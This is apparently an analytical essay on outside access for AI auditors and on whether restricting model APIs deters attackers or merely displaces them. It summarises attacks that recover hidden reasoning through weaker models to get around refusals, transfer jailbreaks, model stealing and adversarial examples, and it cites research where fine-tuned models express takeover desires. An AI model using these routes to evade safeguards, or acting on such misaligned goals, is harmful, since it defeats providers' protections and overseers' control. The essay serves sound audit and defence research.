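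Critics of black-box audits, in which the auditor can only send prompts and read the responses, argue that there are far too many possible prompts to test. An auditor can prove that a fault exists by finding a prompt that triggers it, but can't show that there is no fault. The auditor also can't separate the model from the filters around it, so a refusal might come from a filter that the company could switch off the next day. A company that knows the test questions can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. The critics warn that a clean report from such an audit may do harm by giving regulators and the public confidence they shouldn't have.

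White-box access lets an auditor calculate which changes to a prompt push the model towards failure, while a black-box auditor has to guess. It can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If the model's internal state did not distinguish conservative users from liberal ones, that would be better evidence against such flattery than any number of balanced replies. This example seems optimistic, because a model that has understood what a user wrote will usually represent the user's politics somewhere, whether or not it flatters them. An auditor could still look for evidence that the fault is absent by examining how the model uses that information.

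*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box testing. This method works on any kind of model, and its results describe how the system behaves in practice, filters included, which is an advantage over inspecting a bare model in a laboratory. But the paper leaves open when auditors need more than black-box testing, so it contradicts Casper and colleagues less directly than the two papers' titles suggest.

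Interface restrictions have made this dispute more pressing. In early 2024, ordinary OpenAI customers could use some grey-box and white-box methods because they could see the top five logprobs and fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. Customers of most of the newest closed models have only black-box access.

### Can researchers use open-weight models instead?

These restrictions don't affect models that researchers run themselves, and some findings from those models carry over to closed ones. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by optimising a prompt on an open model and then trying it on the closed one.

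Researchers have looked for emergent misalignment in both closed and open models, so it is a good test of how well findings carry over between them. The GPT-4o result carried over poorly to the 12 open models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested. Only two showed emergent misalignment consistently, and three more showed it in one of two training runs. Both consistent cases, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, have more than 200 billion parameters. A researcher who could test only a few small models would probably have concluded that the GPT-4o result was a fluke.

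Researchers with only small models could even have inferred the wrong trend. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible, but they note that Dickson and colleagues (2025), who tested models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, saw a weak tendency in the opposite direction. That tendency wasn't statistically significant, but a researcher without larger models would have had to extrapolate from it.

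Size also limits who can use open models. At one byte per parameter, the weights of DeepSeek-V3.1 take up 671 gigabytes, so just loading them requires nine graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and training requires more. Hosted services such as Tinker reduce this problem by renting out the hardware.

Findings from one model may not hold for other generations or for other companies' models. Hsiao's instruction to argue for both verdicts lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by 1.9 points and raised GPT-5.4's by 1.3. In one comparison of prefill awareness across 14 models, Anthropic's were consistently the best at spotting replaced replies, so an estimate from other companies' models would have been too low for Claude.

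Open models are most useful for learning how something can happen, such as how training on bad code might affect a model's answers to unrelated questions. They don't help researchers establish facts about a particular product. For example, whether Claude has memorised a certain novel depends on what Anthropic trained it on, so researchers can't find out by experimenting on Llama.

### Separate access for approved researchers

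A provider could withhold a feature from the public and still give it to people it trusts. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to provide such access. A research API could let auditors run their own analyses on a model without copying its weights. Auditors could also write tests on a mock version of the model and have the company run them on the real one. For the most sensitive work, they could visit the company's premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites, and sign confidentiality agreements like those used in financial audits.

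These safeguards would address the main objection to sharing logprobs, which is that they leak information about the model. For a memorisation study, the company could return one probability per passage and withhold the rest of the output. The auditor would then have to trust that the company had run the test on the model it sells.

In the European Union, the code of practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without saying exactly what that is. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, which they match to standards named in the code:

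| Proposed level | Access to the model | Information about it | Standard in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompts and replies, sometimes with reasoning | Minimal | Best practice |
| 2 | Some internals, such as logprobs | Substantial | State of the art |
| 3 | Full internals and fine-tuning | Comprehensive | More innovative methods |

On this reading, a company could meet the first standard without giving evaluators any logprobs. Charnock and colleagues think that level of access might suit a minor update or a low-risk model, but they would expect more for a large increase in ability.

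Existing arrangements mostly give outsiders less access than these proposals would. Casper and colleagues describe two OpenAI programmes for researchers, the Red-Teaming Network and the Preparedness Challenge, which supported the company's own evaluations. As far as was publicly known in 2024, they offered black-box access and limited documentation. Government institutes can test some models before release, but sometimes only briefly. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues include periods of more than 20 working days among their options, which would give evaluators time to design new tests and repeat doubtful ones.

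One review shows in more detail what private information a trusted evaluator can get. METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, assessed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's systems or research. Anthropic gave METR a draft of an internal team's review and five passages that it had removed from the public version of the report, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR published its assessment and, in an earlier version, said it had tried to mark where its conclusions depended on private evidence. Anthropic also asked its reviewers to comment on whether the removals were appropriate.

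That last step is a useful check, because readers who can't see the missing text learn whether an outsider agreed with leaving it out. But METR describes receiving documents and answers, which Casper and colleagues would call outside-the-box access. This doesn't replace experiments with logprobs or fine-tuning. METR also relied on public evidence, including other outsiders' research and its own measurements of the model's abilities.

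In each of these cases, the company decides who gets access and how much. *Frontier AI Auditing* finds the same across the industry, and adds that some developers, including Google DeepMind, don't usually name the outside groups they work with. Companies have reasons besides secrecy to be cautious. Charnock and colleagues mention that supervised access takes staff time and that an evaluator who works for several companies could carry know-how between them. Casper and colleagues suspect that companies also limit access because a thorough audit might expose poor performance or careless risk management.

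Legal protection for good-faith testing, often called a safe harbour, would help people whom no company has selected. A researcher who studies jailbreaks from an ordinary account sends the same requests as an attacker, and one who collects thousands of replies can look like a distiller. Either may lose the account or worry about a lawsuit. Under a safe harbour, the provider would promise not to punish research that follows agreed rules, such as reporting a flaw privately before publishing it. If the provider also judges who acted in good faith, the promise is weakest for the research that embarrasses the provider most. A safe harbour also doesn't restore removed features, so a researcher with full legal protection still can't see Claude's logprobs.

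### What approval can't replace

Chauvin's monitoring worked partly because the requests looked like anyone else's. The team warns that a provider could learn to recognise such requests and answer only those consistently. If the requests come from a special research account, the provider already knows who is sending them. An evaluator can compare the research account with an ordinary one, but only through features that both have. If only the research account returns logprobs, outsiders can't use them to check what the public is getting.

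Approved evaluators also depend on the company for their next invitation. This needn't make them dishonest, and METR's practice of marking private evidence is one way to limit the problem. Financial auditing has a stronger remedy, because American law sets rules for auditors' independence instead of leaving auditors and their clients to handle conflicts of interest themselves. Casper and colleagues suggest similar rules for AI. They also worry that if voluntary black-box audits continue for long enough, regulators will accept them as normal.

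People without an institutional affiliation lose the most. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) observes that well-funded institutions and customers with enterprise contracts can already experiment with the latest models for longer and on a larger scale than most independent researchers. An application process adds to that advantage because it favours applicants with a known employer and a record of similar work.

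Requiring special access also favours questions that sound sensible in advance. Betley and colleagues ran their experiment with a product that any paying customer could use. If they had needed special access, they would have had to persuade a company that training a model on insecure code might make it express a desire to take over the world, before anyone had seen that happen.

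## Do attackers simply take another route?

Restricting one model may only send many attackers to another. Someone who wants help with malware may get it from an older model, another company's model or one they run themselves. But a researcher who wants to know whether Claude has memorised a novel has to study Claude.

### The cheapest route left

A restriction matters to an attacker only if the cheapest route it leaves open costs more than the cheapest route did before:

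added cost = cheapest route after the restriction − cheapest route before it

Suppose an attacker can get the same harmful answer by three routes, which cost $20, $400 and $3,000 in accounts, replies and labour. A provider can close all three, but how much each closure adds to the attacker's cost depends on the order.

| Order of closing | First closure | Second closure | Third closure |
|---|---|---|---|
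| $20, $400, $3,000 | +$380 | +$2,600 | No route left |
| $400, $20, $3,000 | $0 | +$2,980 | No route left |
| $3,000, $400, $20 | $0 | $0 | No route left |

Closing the $400 route adds nothing to the attacker's cost while the $20 route is open, but it adds $2,600 once the $20 route is closed. A provider that tests its restrictions one at a time could therefore dismiss a useful restriction. In the bottom row, developers lose two features before the attacker's cost rises.

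The added cost stops an attacker only if it makes the route more expensive than the answer is worth to them. An attacker willing to spend $1,000 will take a $400 route but not a $3,000 one. Real routes also differ in more than price. A weaker model may give a worse answer, and an amateur may never hear of the $400 route.

### Attacks that need only the answer

Researchers studied this kind of substitution years before chatbots, using classifiers, models that label images or rows of data. Many classifier APIs returned a confidence score with each label, much as language model APIs later returned logprobs. The obvious defence was to hide the scores.

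Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, first showed how much the scores gave away. In logistic regression, a simple and common kind of classifier, the score p for an input x satisfies

log(p / (1 − p)) = w · x + b

where the weights w and the constant b are the model's secret. Each query gives one equation. A loan model that looks only at income and debt has two weights and one constant, so three queries are enough to solve for all of it. The team copied a model for recognising handwritten digits, which they had trained on Amazon's service, with 650 queries. This took 70 seconds and cost seven cents.

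Without scores, an attacker can still look for inputs where the label changes and train a copy on them. For two-class linear models, this took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as with scores. For models with more classes, it took 26,000, which was 100 times as many as with scores. But at Amazon's price of a hundredth of a cent per prediction, the hundredfold increase would have raised the bill from about three cents to $2.60.

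Neural networks were harder to copy. With 108,200 queries per model, the copies agreed with the originals on about 99% of test inputs. The team thought more queries might improve the copies, but doubted that stealing a model would then cost less than paying for the service. That might deter a customer who wants to avoid fees, but would hardly deter a rival who wants the model. Rounding the scores to two or three decimal places weakened the attack on the multiclass models, but the attack still worked far better than it did with labels alone.

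Cryptographers have since tried to recover a neural network's exact parameters using only the labels it outputs. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) found that one step of the extraction can become exponentially harder as networks get deeper. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) made extraction several orders of magnitude faster on small networks. Neither result suggests that anyone could recover a large language model this way.

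In an evasion attack, the attacker tries to make a classifier err, for example by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) measured how many queries it took to make a public image classifier give a wrong label chosen by the attacker. The last column gives the cost of those queries at a commercial service's price of $2.40 per 1,000.

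| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries per image | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

Hiding the scores made a real difference here, but better methods kept reducing it. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced a method that starts from an image the classifier already gets wrong and moves it towards the original image in small steps, keeping only the steps that preserve the mistake. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) needed 1,000 queries to reach a success rate that the earlier method reached only after 20,000.

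Attackers could also develop most of an attack on other models. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) describes a test that used 20 substitute models to design altered images for Google's commercial image service. The alterations changed the service's top label for 91% of images, with an average of 2.9 queries per image. An attacker who needs so few queries has little use for scores. This result isn't directly comparable with the $6,480 attack, because causing any mistake is easier than causing a chosen one.

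The third kind of attack, membership inference, tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. If a model was trained only on cancer patients, learning that someone's record was included reveals that they had cancer. Early attacks relied on confidence scores, which tend to be higher for records in the training data. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, instead measured how much they had to alter a record to change its label, since training records also tend to need larger changes. On a standard set of images, this matched the score-based attack after about 2,500 queries, at roughly $0.25 per record.

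They then tested MemGuard, a defence that distorts the scores without changing the labels. On a location dataset, it cut the accuracy of the score-based attack from 92.6% to 50.0%, which is no better than guessing. A label-only attack was 89.2% accurate both with and without the defence. *OSLO* (2024) described a label-only attack that needs just one query to the target.

Even without probabilities, a language model's output gives an attacker much more information than a label does. As described earlier, hiding logprobs made stealing a model's last layer about ten times as expensive, and Javaheri and colleagues found that a distiller who continues with reinforcement learning does not need the full hidden reasoning. Both results fit the older pattern, in which hiding part of the output made attacks harder, but later methods could reduce the added difficulty.

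### Other models from the same company

Providers usually sell several models with different levels of protection. Panfilov and colleagues recovered hidden reasoning from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models by giving the encrypted reasoning to a weaker, less protected model from the same company, which could read and reveal it. They didn't have to jailbreak the strongest models. Training a strong model to keep its reasoning private therefore didn't protect that reasoning if a weaker model would reveal it.

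The same weakness offered a way around refusals. The hidden reasoning sometimes contained hazardous information even when the visible answer safely rejected the request, according to the team's summary, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces*. Training a model to refuse in its answer had left this other route to the information open. After the providers repaired the flaw, the compaction leak at OpenAI again let researchers move reasoning between models, as Townsend (2026) reports in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*.

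A simpler route is to use an older model. Claude models released before Opus 4.6 still accept prefill, so the restriction hinders only attackers who need capabilities the older models lack. The provider could retire those models sooner, but honest customers would then have to rewrite working software.

### Other companies

In December 2026, The Information cited people with direct knowledge in *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*, which reported that many Chinese companies had turned to distilling Google's latest models after Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences. *Chinese AI Firms Are Now Distilling Google's Gemini 4* (Faisal, 2026) adds from the same report that the targets were Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon, and that Google was banning suspicious accounts and preparing further measures. The report did not name the Chinese companies,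 and Google had not commented publicly.

This is the most direct evidence of displacement so far, but it doesn't show how much of the lost traffic moved. The crackdowns may not have been the only cause, because Gemini 4 was new and distillers are drawn to new models, as MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model showed.

Even partial displacement makes one company's defence much less effective. OpenAI raised the average number of attempts needed to extract a protected trace from about two to about 500, according to figures O'Shei relays. If an equally useful trace from another company takes four attempts, the distiller needs only twice as many attempts as before. Protecting its own reasoning may be enough for OpenAI commercially, but safety depends mostly on the company with the weakest defence.

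Restrictions can also shift attackers from one resource to another. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It links the growing use of American models' outputs to China's effort to offset limits on its access to chips. On this account, distillation partly substitutes for the computing power that export controls withhold.

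### Open-weight models

An attacker who runs an open-weight model faces no interface restrictions but gives up some ability. Recent estimates put the best open models three to seven months behind the best closed ones.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open models took to match closed models' scores. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) combines an average from the research group Epoch AI with its own estimate based on METR's data about the length of tasks that models can complete. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) covers only cybersecurity.

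| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro against earlier closed models | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, cited by Mozilla | Average gap on a general index of ability | About 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks that models can complete | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 on an index of cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |

Mozilla's figure also shows how much capability an attacker loses by using an open model instead of a closed one. The length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)). For open models the length doubles every 3.9 months, so this gap would shrink if both trends continued.

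Suppose the attacker in the three-route example could also get the harmful answer for $500 from an open-weight model, a route the provider can't close. Closing the $20 route still adds $380 to the attacker's cost, but closing the $400 route now adds only $100, and closing the $3,000 route adds nothing. The provider can't raise this attacker's cost by more than $480, however much it removes from its API.

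Restricting a model to withhold an ability achieves little if open models already have it. If only the best closed models have it, the restriction might keep it scarce for a few months, or perhaps half a year for hacking. Benchmarks could understate or overstate this lag, because a model can match an older rival's score and still be less useful for a particular crime. The lag may also depend partly on the restrictions themselves. If open models keep up by distilling closed ones, better protection of the closed models' reasoning should make open models fall further behind.

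Attackers have a much harder time switching to another system when they want something that only one system holds. A thief who wants the supplier quotes in Maya's mailbox can't get them from an open-weight model, or from an assistant built on another company's model unless Maya uses it. If a narrow reply tool stops her assistant from sending the quotes, the thief has to find another way into the mailbox, such as tricking Maya into giving up her password. The thief could have tried that before she had an assistant, so the narrow tool at least keeps the assistant from becoming an easier route.

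### Is this security through obscurity?

Security engineers use "security through obscurity" to criticize systems that are safe only while attackers don't know how they work. Cryptographers have held since the nineteenth century that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. On this view, a provider that hides logprobs or reasoning leaves the real weakness in place.

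The MemGuard result supports the objection. The defence looked nearly perfect against the attacks its designers had tested, but the model leaked as much as before. Choquette-Choo and colleagues call this "confidence masking". They found that only changes to training, such as strong limits on how closely a model can fit its examples, meaningfully reduced the leak. Brendel and colleagues had made a similar complaint about evasion. When simple defences block most known attacks, it is hard to tell whether a model is robust or the attacks are too weak, and this had already led to premature claims of safety.

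But some restrictions don't depend on obscurity. An attacker who knows exactly how Anthropic's API rejects prefill still can't use prefill on the newer models. Tying encrypted reasoning to its conversation relies on a secret key, which the cryptographers' rule allows. The objection does apply to the weaknesses a restriction leaves in place. For example, removing prefill doesn't make a model's refusals any deeper, so an attacker can exploit the same weakness with an output schema.

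Defenders of restrictions can reply that a measure attackers can get around is still useful if it makes attacks slower, more expensive or easier to detect. Delay helps most when somebody uses the time. For example, six months in which only closed models can find a certain kind of software flaw would help if software makers used those models to repair their products first.

Cost excludes some attackers, since few vandals would pay $6,480 to fool a classifier with one image. But a twentyfold gain in efficiency, like the one *HopSkipJumpAttack* achieved on a different task, would cut the cost to $324, so providers can't assume it will stay high.

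An attack that needs millions of queries should be easier to detect than one that needs thousands, and OpenAI did detect and disrupt the July campaign against its models' reasoning. But attackers can spread their queries over many accounts. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* describes a single proxy network, a service that resells access through other people's or fake accounts, with more than 20,000 accounts. Split evenly across 20,000 accounts, 2.7 million queries would be only 135 per account. When Anthropic banned accounts of this kind, others replaced them within hours.

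Detection also deters only if it costs the attacker something:

expected cost = price of the attack + chance of detection × loss if detected

If an attack costs $400 and carries a 50% chance of losing a $10 account, the expected cost is $405, of which detection adds only $5. Just Security argues for this reason that companies' technical defences won't deter Chinese laboratories, and that the US government should impose larger losses. It proposes that the government first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on a trade blacklist that restricts their purchases of American technology, then impose full financial sanctions if they continue. The article acknowledges that China might retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals. Such penalties could affect a known company that needs to buy chips, but would do little against an anonymous criminal.

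Restricting an interface can make attacks harder to detect. When an attacker uses a provider's API, the provider can see the requests, ban the account and learn from the method. If closing a feature drives the attacker to an open-weight model on rented hardware, the provider can no longer see what the attacker is doing. A provider that already monitors an easy attack route well may therefore have a reason to leave it open, at least if an open model could perform the same attacks anyway.

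The obscurity objection is right that a restricted interface is no evidence of a safe model, but the restriction may still be useful if it makes attacks harder. Its value depends on how much harder an attack is once the attacker has considered every other route, and providers seldom publish the information outsiders would need to work this out.

### How to tell deterrence from displacement

A fall in attacks on one company could mean that attackers have stopped or that they have moved elsewhere. Suppose distillers take 10 million replies a month from company A and 2 million from its rivals. After company A tightens its defences, they take 1 million from A and 8 million from the rivals. Company A can truthfully report a 90% fall, but the total has dropped only 25%, from 12 million to 9 million, because two-thirds of A's lost traffic has moved to the rivals. The falls in extraction that Anthropic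 and OpenAI have reported don't show whether this happened, because neither figure covers other companies' models. To find out, the companies would have to count suspicious traffic in the same way and pool the results, broken down by model to reveal moves to older ones.

Resale prices would help show whether attackers had switched routes, without anyone having to catch them. If stolen reasoning had become scarce, the networks that resell access should charge more for data that still serves the same purpose. A steady price would suggest that buyers had found an equally cheap source.

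A provider could test whether attackers switch methods within its own service by first closing a feature for a random half of accounts. If attempts to get harmful answers by other methods then rose in that half, attackers would be switching. If attempts through the closed feature fell and use of other methods didn't rise, attackers would have either given up or gone elsewhere, and the provider couldn't tell which from its own records. Attackers with many accounts could also move between the two halves, which would make the comparison less reliable.

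If the improved defences deter distillers, the lag between open and closed models should eventually grow by more than changes in chip supply could explain. Raschka's figure of 93 days is shorter than the four months that Mozilla reported in September, but the two use different measures, and most of the new defences are too recent to have had much effect on finished models.

A company that abstained from distilling rivals' models would probably progress more slowly. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's parent company, barred its researchers from the practice and accepted slower progress. The ban came years before the United States threatened sanctions, so it is an example of abstention but not evidence that anything deterred the company. Internal rules, job advertisements and research papers could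 show whether other companies have since made the same choice. The documents that Reuters reviewed instead suggest a move towards more sophisticated ways of using American models' outputs.
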